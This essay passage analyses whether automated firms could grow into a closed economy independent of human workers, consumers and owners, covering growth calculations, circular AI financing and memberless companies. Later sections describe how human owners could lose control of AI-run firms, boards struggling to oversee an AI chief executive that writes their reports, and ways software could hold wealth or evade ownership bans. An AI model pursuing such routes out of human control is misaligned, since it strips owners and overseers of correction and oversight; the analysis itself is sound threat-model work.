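An automated economy needs robots and computing to supply its labour, so Binder added an industry for each to the table. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the price of a mass-produced humanoid robot body at $30,000. Paying a person $30 for every hour of the year would cost about $260,000, so a robot that did the same work would pay for itself in about six weeks. Such robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but companies make few of them. Binder expects the price to fall a long way because the body uses much the same parts as a car.

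The computation that controls the robots runs in data centres. Binder used Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain. By that estimate, one server with eight graphics processors, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the building and power supply, could replace about 130 workers. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so this is among the least certain numbers in the calculation.

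With these costs included, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at present running hours, compared with 1.1 years when labour is free. If the robots cost ten times as much and each worker took ten times as much computing to replace, it would double in 2.1 years. Binder tells general readers that a tenfold rise in these costs would not significantly affect the growth rate, but that fits poorly with his own figures, in which the doubling time rises by about three-quarters. His broader point still holds, because an economy that doubles every two years grows more than ten times as fast as any rich country does now.

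### Depletion, delays and consumption

Binder then added several factors that would slow growth. The table shows the annual growth rate after each addition, with the doubling time in brackets. Each row includes the factors in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run present hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
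| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Mining that takes twice as much capital | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| Time to build and install | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

The mining row allows for poorer ores and deeper wells. Oil is a bigger problem than metals. Iron is plentiful, and although copper would become much harder to mine, aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building a second capital stock as large as the world's present one would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of roughly 1,500 billion that companies could still recover. Reaching five times the present stock would take more oil than remains.

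Construction delays slow growth because capital produces nothing until the factory is finished. In an economy that doubles every ten months, steel that sits in an unfinished building for two years could have contributed to more than two doublings in that time. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder assumed average waits of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because builders commit materials gradually, a six-month wait corresponds to roughly a year of construction, which is demanding but plausible.

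The last row depends on how much people choose to consume, and Binder estimated it using a standard economic model of saving. In his simpler illustration for general readers, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods to households. People can therefore still receive goods in a fast-growing economy, although the fastest possible growth leaves nothing for them.

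Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 industrial countries, using coarser tables, and set aside Britain and Ireland because their figures looked unreliable. The others had doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years, with Germany the slowest, so the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of US industry.

### A different economy, short of energy

An economy growing at its maximum rate would make a different mix of goods. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and primary metals, such as steel and aluminium, from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* warns against taking the exact shares literally, since prices would change with the mix, but the shift towards heavy industry is very large.

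The present economy couldn't immediately start doubling every year, because it has too few machine tools and too many shops. Binder modelled the transition with a simpler table of 71 industries. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while yearly robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. At first, prices of physical goods would rise as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, and factories might well employ more people than they do now.

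Energy is the tightest limit in these calculations because every industry uses it and power stations need a lot of capital per dollar of output. For example, if a solar farm and its batteries take two years to generate the energy needed to build another set, solar power can't grow by more than about half its size per year, even if everything else is free.

Giving up fossil fuels lowers the limit on growth. Binder's model economy grows at 0.79 a year on the present mix of fuels, with plants running around the clock and no allowances for mining, delays or consumption. The rate falls to 0.50 if nuclear plants replace the whole grid, and to 0.45 if solar farms with four hours of battery storage replace it, assuming the costs expected for 2030. Cheaper batteries would narrow the gap, but a clean automated economy would still grow more slowly than one that burned coal and gas.

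### What the calculation assumes

All of these figures assume full automation. Binder supposes that AI can do the work people do and robots can do the physical part, then asks how fast the factories could multiply. He acknowledges this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, writing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which "may be right". His claim that the autonomous sector needs no inputs from the rest of the economy follows from the assumption and isn't a finding.

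Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show explosive growth to be possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This seems fair. The calculations considerably weaken the common objection that a closed automated economy would grow too slowly to matter, but they don't show whether engineers can remove the need for human labour.

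The tables also don't show gaps that would matter to an engineer. One row for semiconductors covers thousands of products, and a single missing chemical could stop the whole industry without changing the figures. The tables include imported chips that US manufacturers bought, but Binder treats the United States as a closed economy. His calculation in effect assumes that US plants could make all the foreign parts by US methods at roughly the price US firms paid.

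### How small could a closed group be?

Binder's economy contains every industry from the start, while Critch's production web starts as a handful of companies. For Critch's story to work, a fairly small group of companies has to be able to split off and grow while the rest of the economy stays much as it is.

Since January 2026, people who write about AI and growth have debated whether production can close on itself without human labour by asking whether the economy is more like a pipeline or a graph. In a pipeline, everything passes through every stage, so the slowest stage limits the whole. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If machines take over a share X of the work and the rest goes no faster, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − X). Automating 90% of the work can therefore raise output at most tenfold, however fast the machines become.

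An economy can be drawn as a graph, a set of points joined by links, where each point is a production process and each link is an input that one process takes from another. People who prefer this picture argue that a cluster of processes can grow by itself as long as it takes nothing essential from processes that can't grow as fast. Mines, smelters, machine shops and robot plants might form such a cluster. They don't need more surgeons or lawsuits, so slow growth in hospitals and courts wouldn't hold them back. The industrial revolution followed a somewhat similar pattern, as factory output grew many times over without farms needing to grow as much.

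The main objection is that production processes are too interdependent for a cluster of automated firms to split off. Almost every process needs steel, concrete or copper wire, or something made with them, and those depend on hundreds of other products. To split off, the cluster would have to make nearly all of these staples about as cheaply as everyone else does. It might then have to be as large as the economy of a big country, and Amdahl's law would apply inside it. Econlib's *the supply web* describes the same interdependence in another context, quoting the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer, who calls production "more like a tangled web than a chain", and the economist Don Boudreaux, who writes that nearly every productive enterprise is connected to every other.

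However, a link restricts the cluster only if the input is essential and has no substitute inside the cluster. A mining company may buy office space, staff lunches and payroll software, but a mine without people would need none of them. Full automation would remove many of the links that make today's economy look so interconnected, but would leave those between metals, machines, chemicals and energy.

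Construction, machinery, metals, metal products, vehicles and electronics make up about 62% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, but only about 10% of US output today. These shares roughly suggest that a cluster built around those industries could be much smaller than the economy it grew out of. A tenth of US output is still more than most countries produce, so the objectors may be roughly right about the size even if they are wrong that a cluster can't form.

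The range of goods a group makes is also distinct from the quantity of each. In principle, a tiny group could make everything, with one small plant per product, but the cost would be high. Suppose the smallest sensible chip plant makes 500,000 chips a year and the group needs 5,000. The group can pay something like 100 times the normal cost per chip, grow 100 times larger, or sell 99% of its chips to outsiders. Small factories with cheap automated engineering would weaken this constraint, and people on the graph side expect AI to provide them.

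The case that production can run without human labour also depends on AI becoming as good at designing machines and fixing production lines as it already is at writing software. Small differences in reliability matter because they compound. If a line has 1,000 steps and each works 99.99% of the time, about 90% of products get through without a fault. If each step works 99.9% of the time, only 37% do. Economists call this the O-ring problem, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. An engineer who makes a few steps slightly worse can ruin a good line, and AI engineers who avoided such mistakes could make automation pay in many plants where it now fails. Nobody has yet shown that AI can do this across a whole chain of industries, from ore to finished machine tools.

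### Chips and flexible materials

Chips are probably the hardest single product for a closed group of automated firms to make for itself. A modern chip plant needs extremely pure chemicals and precise machines from specialist suppliers, many of which have few competitors. Chips also cost little to ship and keep for years, so the group would have good reason to go on buying them. Designers of self-copying machines call such parts "vitamins", because the machine needs them in small amounts and can't make them itself. The low share of data centres in Binder's economy reflects how cheap computing would be there, but it doesn't show how easily the group could do without its chip supplier.

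Robots handle rigid parts easily but struggle with cloth, foam sheets and loose cables, which change shape, and workers still assemble most of the wire bundles that go into cars. Manufacturers often get round the problem by changing the product. Refrigerator makers inject liquid foam between the walls, where it sets, so nobody has to fit a sheet of insulation. Carmakers can replace some cables with stiff metal bars that a robot bolts into place. A closed group of automated firms could redesign its own machines similarly, since it wouldn't have to satisfy human customers who want features such as soft seats.

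Binder thinks the main obstacle has been control, and that the hardware is already good enough. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and people with simple two-pronged hook prostheses farm and weld. AI-controlled robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These examples suggest that a clumsy hand can do skilled work under good control. They are less informative about speed and cost, because a factory that competes on price usually can't work as slowly as an operator handling radioactive waste.

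### The last tasks that need people

Binder argues that if machines could do 19 tasks out of 20, the need for people in the last one would hardly matter for growth. If each task now takes the same number of workers, the people released from the other 19 could all move to the last one, and production could rise 20-fold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings, or about five years at 1.2 years each. By then, he thinks, somebody would probably have automated the last task too.

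The estimate assumes that the released workers can do the remaining task. Most of them could start sorting laundry within a week, but very few could start maintaining the machines that print circuits on silicon that soon, and training takes years. In the worst case, none of the released workers could learn the task and the others couldn't work any faster, so output wouldn't rise at all. The true limit lies somewhere between current output and 20 times that, depending on which tasks turn out to be last.

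Even the full 20-fold increase would fall far short of the closure that step 2 requires. During that expansion, nearly everyone would be working at the one job machines couldn't do, and employers would be competing for them. This would be more like a boom in human labour than like the mass retirement in Critch's story.

Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, expect production to need human labour at first and later do without it. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they describe three phases. AI systems first direct human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without human help, and eventually manufacturers build things atom by atom. Andon Labs' shop and café already resemble the first phase on a tiny scale, with an agent planning the shifts and people filling the shelves.

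A few workers could still have strong bargaining power during the change. In the steel-and-robots loop, a technician whose work every robot needed could, much like the chipmaker, ask for most of what the loop produced beyond its own upkeep. That power would last until the companies had trained a machine to do the job or stockpiled enough finished robots to wait the technician out.

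## Who would buy, if not people

Even if engineers solved every problem in the last section and a group of automated firms could make everything it used, the firms would still need buyers. Step 3 of the argument requires nearly all of those buyers to be other firms in the group.

### The case that production needs consumers

A steelworks sells to a truck maker, the truck maker sells to a haulier, and the haulier carries food to shops. If households stopped buying food, the shops would cancel their deliveries, the haulier would cancel its next truck, and the steelworks would lose an order. Each firm has work because people at the end of the chain want to eat, and without those people none of the firms would have a reason to produce.

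The most familiar version of this objection is about wages. In *When AIs become consumers*, the media theorist Rushkoff (2025) asks who will buy AI services, or the products of companies that use them, if workers no longer earn anything. He recalls Henry Ford's view that his assembly-line workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford. But when a company replaces a worker with a machine, the money it spent on wages goes to the machine's maker, to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices, and all of them can spend it. The economy might then make fewer family cars and more palaces and private rockets. Many people could be ruined, but total sales need not fall for long.

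Graeme, a commenter on Alexander's post, based the objection on owners instead. He argued that even if AI made nearly everyone economically obsolete, a few million exceptionally rich people would remain, and they would still want things. He could picture software replacing managers and investors, but he couldn't see how "an economy without outputs" would come to exist.

Murphy developed the objection further in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), written for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market think tank. He relied on the economist Carl Menger, who argued in 1871 that goods get their value from the people who finally use them. Vineyards are expensive because people will pay for wine, not the other way around. Winemakers bid for grapes, and grape growers bid for land. If nobody drank wine, the grapes, the bottling plant and the land would lose the value that wine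 gave them, and a firm that kept buying them would lose money. Murphy concluded that every business, whether a person or an algorithm runs it, has to earn a profit, which ties it to what its customers want.

### How a closed loop could start

Alexander raised a similar objection to his own argument on Slate Star Codex. In a world with people and no companies, the first companies would have to sell to people. Later companies could sell to earlier ones, but every company in the chain would still serve people, directly or indirectly. Nobody wants a loop of companies that serves no one, so nobody would pay to set one up. Alexander concluded that such a loop could form only by accident, or if somebody rich enough decided to build one.

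Alexander's example of an accident is a pair of pricing algorithms that pushed a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million by responding to each other's prices. That loop only changed prices and produced nothing. He also suggested a slower accident. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest person, and each layer serves the next slightly badly, the mine's work could end up having little to do with what anybody wants. For example, if each layer devotes 99% of its work to the needs of the next, only about 37% of the work at the far end would serve people. He wondered whether some companies were already like this, and mentioned proposals to spend millions on floating platforms midway between New York and London, where traders could exploit the time that signals take to cross the ocean.

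The historical argument explains how companies begin, but a company can change its customers later. Nvidia sold graphics chips to people who played video games long before data centres became its main customers. The change happened because data centres ordered more and paid more, not because anyone planned to push the players aside. Data centres still ultimately serve people, so this isn't a closed loop, but a firm could move from human buyers to automated ones in the same way, one profitable sale at a time. The steel and robot companies might begin by supplying carmakers and come to trade mostly with each other because each had become the other's best customer.

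### Growth without shoppers

The reply to the objection that an economy needs human consumers is that investment is also final demand, so a firm's purchase of machines can replace a household's purchase of consumer goods.

Suppose a group of automated firms has $200 billion of capital, and each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of goods a year after the firms pay for inputs and replace worn-out capital. In the first year they produce $100 billion of goods. The households that own them receive $10 billion in dividends and spend it on the firms' goods, and the firms spend the other $90 billion on new machines from one another. The firms therefore sell everything they produce, and the $100 billion they take in covers both the dividends and the machines.

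The next year they have $290 billion of capital and produce $145 billion. If households still receive only $10 billion a year, output reaches $693 billion in the sixth year, nearly seven times what it was at the start. The households' share has fallen from 10% to 1.4%, and they are no better off, even though every firm has sold its goods at a profit.

In 1905 Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky imagined an economy in which machines had replaced every worker but one, and claimed that it could still expand and sell all its output. Rosa Luxemburg replied in 1913 that capitalists would have no reason to build machines only to build more machines. Renaud and Cockshott (2016) returned to the question, using von Neumann's growth model to study how general robotisation would affect profits. AI-related investment now accounts for a substantial share of economic growth, according to *Financing the AI boom* (2026),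 a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements.

The arithmetic shows that a group of firms could grow with almost no sales to people, so the consumer objection is wrong about what is possible. Luxemburg's question is still open because somebody has to keep choosing to reinvest. People usually save to spend more later, and a household that never drew on its savings would have gone without for nothing. In the example, the owners could raise their dividends from $10 billion to $50 billion at any time, and the firms would still grow.

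Some owners might not want to consume what their firms earn. Rich people often keep accumulating wealth beyond anything they could use, because they care about rank or power. Two rival states could put everything into factories and weapons, since whichever consumed more would fall behind. An investment program told to maximise its fund would also reinvest forever if nobody changed its instructions. In each case, demand would come from the pursuit of growth rather than from consumption.

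Rushkoff adds another candidate, the AI agents themselves. He describes a future he thinks some technology billionaires hope for, in which agents earn digital currency by doing jobs for companies and spend it on energy, memory, network access and processing power. But an agent that buys processing power to do a job is like a taxi driver who buys fuel and stops buying it when nobody wants a ride. The agent's purchases are intermediate demand, and they could keep an economy going only if the companies hiring the agents had some other reason to expand.

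### Murphy and the mines

Murphy objected that people own the ore, and he also had a technical objection to the loop between the steel and robot companies. He wrote that both companies could stay in business only if a unit of steel and a unit of robots always had the same market value, which would mean nobody earned a return.

That would follow if one unit of steel made exactly one unit of robots and vice versa. In the last section's example, a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel to build, and producing a tonne of steel wears out a tenth of a robot. If a robot sells for about 4.5 tonnes of steel, the robot company turns 2 tonnes into 4.5, and the steel company uses up about 0.45 tonnes' worth of robot to make 1 tonne. Each company gets back about 2.24 times what it spent in every period, and the pair can grow by the same factor. The price follows from the two recipes and the condition that both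 companies earn the same return, without any human consumer. Menger's followers could answer that steel has value only because somebody wants it, but here the robot company can be the one that wants it.

Murphy's stronger argument is about who owns the ore. He ended his article by claiming that machines could control only those resources they had acquired "by providing goods and services to the original (human) owners". As the commenter on Murphy's blog pointed out, this would still allow the companies to buy the mines.

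Suppose a family owns a mine worth $30 million, and the two companies have $1 million between them. If their wealth doubles every year, they can buy the mine in five years. The family could take part of the price in shares of the companies, and so keep a say and an income. If it took money and spent it on houses and travel, the companies, or firms they trade with, would have to supply those things, so for a while the loop would serve people. Once the family had spent the money, it would have nothing the companies needed. The companies could then go on trading steel for robots without a human customer, having broken no law and violated no property right. Murphy's argument shows that people would be paid for what they gave up, but not that they would keep anything.

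His one remaining defence is his reply that the companies would have owners too. Whether it would hold depends on what owners can enforce, which is the subject of the next section.

The companies could also inherit the mine, for example if its owner left it to a software-managed trust with instructions to keep expanding. Murphy prefers the term "customers" to "consumers" because charities and religious bodies also buy things for purposes other than personal use. By that definition the trust is a customer, and its demand would affect prices in proportion to its wealth.

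Alexander thought such entities would matter little. He imagined a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research, so that 0.1% of the preferences guiding the economy are the charity's and 99.9% are still human. But the charity's share would grow if it reinvested everything while people spent part of their income. If its wealth grew by 5% a year and everyone else's by 2%, it would own half of all wealth in about 240 years. Binder estimates that an automated US economy would grow at a rate of 0.45 a year without consumption and 0.23 with it. If the charity's wealth grew at the first rate and everyone else's at the second, the charity would reach half in about 31 years.

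Taxes, spending rules or other savers doing the same thing would slow this accumulation. When the London merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797, he left most of his fortune to accumulate for generations, and Parliament limited such arrangements in 1800. Alexander's rule that influence follows money is correct, but it protects people only while they keep most of the money.

### People as the last customers

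Some people who expect rapid automation think human customers will still direct the economy. On this view, AI does nearly all office work within about three years and most physical work a year or two after that, but it remains a tool with no preferences of its own, even about whether it is running. Many companies would need only one to three people, to decide the company's purpose. Output might double every one to three years, and governments would pay everyone a regular income from public investments in private companies, partly to keep people buying and partly to prevent a revolt. The poorest would live well by today's standards but still feel poor compared with trillionaires.

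People who hold this view see no good reason to automate consumption, since consumption is the purpose of all other work. They also argue that parts of an economy that come to serve only themselves tend to collapse, and that economists call these bubbles. They are less sure what would happen if a whole economy became a bubble, but they doubt it would get that far because smaller bubbles would burst first.

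Critics reply that an economy doesn't need mass purchasing power, since spending by the rich can replace it. They also think that owners, companies and states will always want more control over resources than their rivals have, and that this desire can drive growth as well as consumer spending does. People's incomes would then depend on whether they could still threaten the owners. Governments would have good reason to pay millions of unemployed people if those people could wreck power stations and warehouses. The critics expect the payments to end if automated weapons make revolt hopeless.

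The argument about bubbles depends on whether the firms must pay outsiders. In a bubble, companies promise money to lenders and shareholders who want to spend it elsewhere, on pensions or salaries or food. The bubble bursts when the companies can't find enough outside customers to keep those promises. A physically closed group that owed nothing to outsiders would never have this problem, but a group that still bought chips or labour from outside would have it constantly, because without sales to outsiders it would soon run out of money to pay them. Commercial closure can therefore last only if the group is also physically closed, or if outsiders keep lending to it.

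### AI companies that fund their own customers

Today's AI companies rely on that lending, and they already do a lot of business with one another. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that "we are increasingly going to be customers of each other," according to Quartz. In a typical deal, a chip maker or cloud company invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the investor's chips or computing power. Critics call this *circular financing*.

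Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends that money and $5 billion from its own sales on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $15 billion of revenue, but only $5 billion of it came from outside the two companies. In effect, it has exchanged $10 billion of chips for shares in the developer. That may turn out to be a good deal, but an investor can learn little from the revenue about how much anyone else wants the chips.

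Frost, Kansal and colleagues at the BIS measured how common this is among 1,246 firms in *Circular relationships among AI firms* (2026). They found that 55.2% of the money invested in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. In 46.4% of the investment between AI firms, by value, the investor and the recipient also had a supply relationship. These deals made up only 16.1% of the total number, so they were larger than average. According to a French summary, Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé*, the investor was investing in its own customer in 64% of the circular relationships.

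The 46.4% probably overstates how much money moves in a circle, because the study counts a whole funding round even if a supplier contributes only a small part of it. The economists also found ordinary business reasons for the deals. A chip maker sees how fast a customer's orders are growing, so it can judge the risk better than a bank, and a customer may invest in a supplier to secure scarce parts.

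The largest deals pair an investment with a much bigger purchase. The figures below come from Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper's account of the deals, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, which covers the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

| Investor and supplier | AI developer | Investment, including conditional parts | Developer's purchases from the investor | Investment as a share of purchases |
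|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion | $100 billion over eight years | 50% |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $33 billion | at least $110 billion | at most 30% |
| Google | Anthropic | $40 billion | $114.5 billion | 35% |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $5 billion | $44.9 billion | 11% |

The investments total about $128 billion and the purchases about $369 billion. Even if each developer receives all the promised money and spends it with the company that invested it, about two-thirds of the purchases will need other funding. Some of that may come from other AI firms, so money could circulate among more firms than the pairs in the table.

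Headline figures can also mislead. In September 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. According to Liu and Mishra's *Who's paying whom?*, its later commitments are a $30 billion investment and a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a data centre in Ohio. The guarantee costs Nvidia nothing unless somebody fails to pay. On *Is there an AI bubble?*, a website that tracks these deals, Francis (2026) notes that reports in July had put Nvidia's financing for OpenAI at $600 billion.

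### How much demand comes from outside

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best view of a single developer. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). That revenue was 1.8 times the $8.95 billion it spent on computing in the same six months. Only $2.4 billion of the computing bill went on serving paying customers, and most of the rest went on research and training (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). So far, customers have paid for most of what Anthropic buys from its investors.

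Anthropic's future purchases depend on demand growing much further. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost about $103 billion a year once fully delivered. The company's revenue in the most recent quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so customers would have to spend about 50% more just to cover those contracts. That looks achievable after a year of 14-fold growth, though Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed over the summer.

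OpenAI's case is less clear. The market research firm IDC (2026) reports that Microsoft has signed more than $600 billion of AI contracts that it has yet to fulfil, about 45% of which (roughly $270 billion) is for OpenAI. IDC also thinks it is nearly impossible for outsiders to work out how much of the companies' revenue comes from independent customers, because none of the companies has a reason to publish the figure. Liu and Mishra report that the Financial Times found OpenAI's annualised revenue to be $20 billion lower than the company had suggested.

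Nvidia's exposure to its customers has grown quickly. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) judged that such financing drove only a small share of Nvidia's revenue. Its stakes in customers were then worth only a few billion dollars, but by July 2026 they had reached $99 billion, according to Francis, although part of that increase must come from rising share prices. Foroohar, in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, puts Nvidia's total support for its customers at just under $700 billion. That is seven times the value of the stakes, so it presumably includes loans, guarantees and promises to buy unused computing power. She compares it with the $1.3 billion that the network equipment maker Cisco had at risk in customer leases in 2001, but the two totals probably don't count the same things.

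The companies are betting that outsiders will eventually buy far more. Francis cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the AI market must reach $6 trillion a year by 2031 to pay for the data centres, while today's uses would bring in $1.2 to $1.8 trillion by then. Lenders must be paid in the meantime. CoreWeave, a cloud company that has Nvidia as an investor, supplier and customer, paid $640 million in net interest in the second quarter of 2026, a quarter of its revenue. If outside demand disappoints, investors that are also suppliers will see their shares in customers lose value and their orders dry up. The telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel had lent their customers money to buy equipment before the telecoms bubble burst. People who expect self-serving industries to fail have this kind of collapse in mind, and AI companies are exposed to it because they owe money to outsiders.

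A customer outside the AI industry may still be several transactions away from any household. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them use Claude to write software and handle office work. When a haulier buys Claude to plan its routes, the purchase is intermediate demand, and it serves people only if the trucks end up carrying something people want. If the trucks switched to carrying ore between automated mines and smelters, Anthropic's sales would not change, and anyone checking only whether AI companies had customers outside their industry would miss the shift.

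## Who would own the firms

Murphy's last argument against the steel-and-robot loop was that somebody would own both companies. However little automated firms sell to households, their profits belong to their shareholders, and every shareholder is either a person or an organisation with shareholders of its own. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander called humans "the stockholders of last resort". He reasoned that people had to fund the first company, so even if it buys shares in a second, which buys shares in a third, the chain of ownership should end with people. He wasn't certain, and added "is this right?" in brackets.

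Profits that are passed on eventually reach people as long as people own part of every loop of funds that own each other. Suppose people own 60% of fund A and fund B owns the rest, while people own half of fund B and fund A owns the other half. If A receives $100 of profit and both funds pass on everything they get, $60 goes to people and $40 to B. B then pays $20 to people and $20 back to A, which splits it the same way, and after enough rounds people have received the whole $100. But if A and B owned all of each other, the money would circulate between them and never reach anyone.

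### Claim, income and control

A shareholder's right to receive money consists of a legal claim and an income, and control is separate from both. The *claim* is what a court would recognise, such as a name on the share register. The *income* is the money the shareholder receives from dividends or selling shares. *Control* is the power to change what the firm does, for example by ordering a factory to close.

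Companies can already sell a claim and an income separately from control. In 2017 Snap, the maker of Snapchat, sold the public shares that carried no votes. The buyers got a claim and the hope of an income, but no say in the company. Step 4 of the argument requires that owners lose only control. If they also lost the income or the claim, automated firms would no longer enrich people.

### How owners lose control

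The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued in 1932 that many large US companies had so many small shareholders that managers who owned little of the companies ran them as they chose. A small shareholder has little reason to resist. Someone with $10,000 in a $100 billion company would gain only $100 by finding a way to raise its value by 1%, too little to justify learning how to run it. Managers are not completely free, because large investors sometimes buy enough shares to make the effort worthwhile and then force out the chief executive.

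Funds weaken owners' control further. A teacher may pay into a pension fund, which invests in an index fund, which holds shares in a battery maker. The battery maker's profits can reach her through both funds, but the index fund's managers decide how to vote the shares. If software cast those votes and ran the battery maker, people would still collect the profits without having taken part in any decision.

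A board of directors could switch off an AI chief executive just as it can dismiss a human one, but it would be harder for the directors to know when. They might meet eight times a year while the firm signs thousands of contracts a day, and the AI might well write the reports they read. They could use a second AI system to check the first, but the two might share blind spots, as the agents in Anthropic's shop did. They would also need somebody who still knew how to run the factories.

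Demanding cash gives owners one kind of control that doesn't require understanding the business. Directors can check whether half the year's profit reached the shareholders even if they can't judge whether a new plant was worth building. A firm that kept paying its shareholders would enrich them even if nobody knew how it made the money.

A firm that reinvested everything would pay its shareholders nothing. Any one shareholder could sell, but the buyer would be another saver in the same position. Shareholders as a group could live better only if the firms made fewer machines and more of what people want. Courts have occasionally made firms pay dividends. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay a special dividend of about $19 million after Henry Ford had decided to put the profits into expansion, but it let the expansion go ahead.

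Some owners deliberately give up the income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that rich families already set up trusts that leave wealth to their descendants without letting them spend it quickly. They expect such arrangements to spread once nobody can earn back a lost fortune by working. US charitable foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 45% would still grow by about 40%. The heirs and charities would have a claim on enormous wealth, but software would control how nearly all of it was used.

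### Companies with no human member

The legal claim can disappear too, according to Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. His argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible type of US company. Its owners are called members, and a private contract called the operating agreement lays down how it makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

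1. A founder creates an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program, and any machines it needs, to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The company could then own a house, sign contracts and go to court. The program wouldn't have to be intelligent, and Bayern suggests a simple online broker for cloud computing would do. The state could still regulate, sue or dissolve the company like any other.

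Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, objects to the last step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so he argues that a company with no members stops being an LLC. He also expects courts to reject the result as absurd. Bayern replies that the same statute provides for periods without members, and that Virginia lets people form an LLC that has none. A model law that many states have drawn on allows 90 days without a member, and Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change that limit. A company that missed the deadline would only enter a winding-up period, which can last for years. By the time somebody sued, the company might have bought a house or served thousands of customers, and undoing those deals could hurt innocent people.

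Bayern shows that the statutes leave room for such a company, but a court could still refuse to recognize one. Lawmakers who allowed for memberless companies mostly had in mind empty ones that lawyers keep ready for future buyers. A judge could easily treat the 90 days as time to find a new member.

Bayern's other methods avoid the problem because the companies do have members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that they own each other as the two funds do. Or a founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to vote against every change. On a University of Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether such a company really differs from one with no members. Other states generally accept the internal rules of a company's home state, so one permissive state would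 be enough.

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, builds on Bayern's work and finds the result alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) predicts that companies with no human controller would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. A company also gives software an identity under which it can trade and build up wealth without revealing that it is software. Bayern answers that people already abuse ordinary LLCs, and that the law should deal with the harm rather than the form of the company.

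The build-up of wealth matters more to the closed economy than the crime does. A company without human members owes nobody a dividend, so it can reinvest everything unless its operating agreement requires it to give money away. Like Alexander's automated charity, it can then outgrow owners who spend part of what they earn.

Blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain together, offer another route. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, people vote on what to do with a pool of money and programs on the ledger carry out the decisions. Alexander's example was an investment fund called The DAO. In June 2016, weeks after he wrote, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and took about a third of its money. Most of the network's users then adopted a changed version of the ledger that reversed the theft, which showed that the people whose computers ran the organisation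 had the final say even though it had no boss.

Alexander also imagined a ride-sharing program that takes Bitcoin and pays anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but it would have to arrest every driver and passenger to destroy the business. Automated mines and factories would be easier to stop in one respect, because the police can find them.

### What the law allows now

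According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws against legal personhood for AI, and Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts such bills in twelve states and also lists Tennessee as having passed one.

A law that only denies personhood to AI might not affect Bayern's companies, because in his scheme an LLC owns the property, and the law already treats an LLC as a person. Ohio's bill goes further. According to the legislature's analysis, an AI system could not own property or serve as a director or manager, and its assets would belong to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. That would restore a human or corporate owner, at least on paper, but a company could probably get around the ban on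 AI managers by appointing a human who signs whatever the software proposes.

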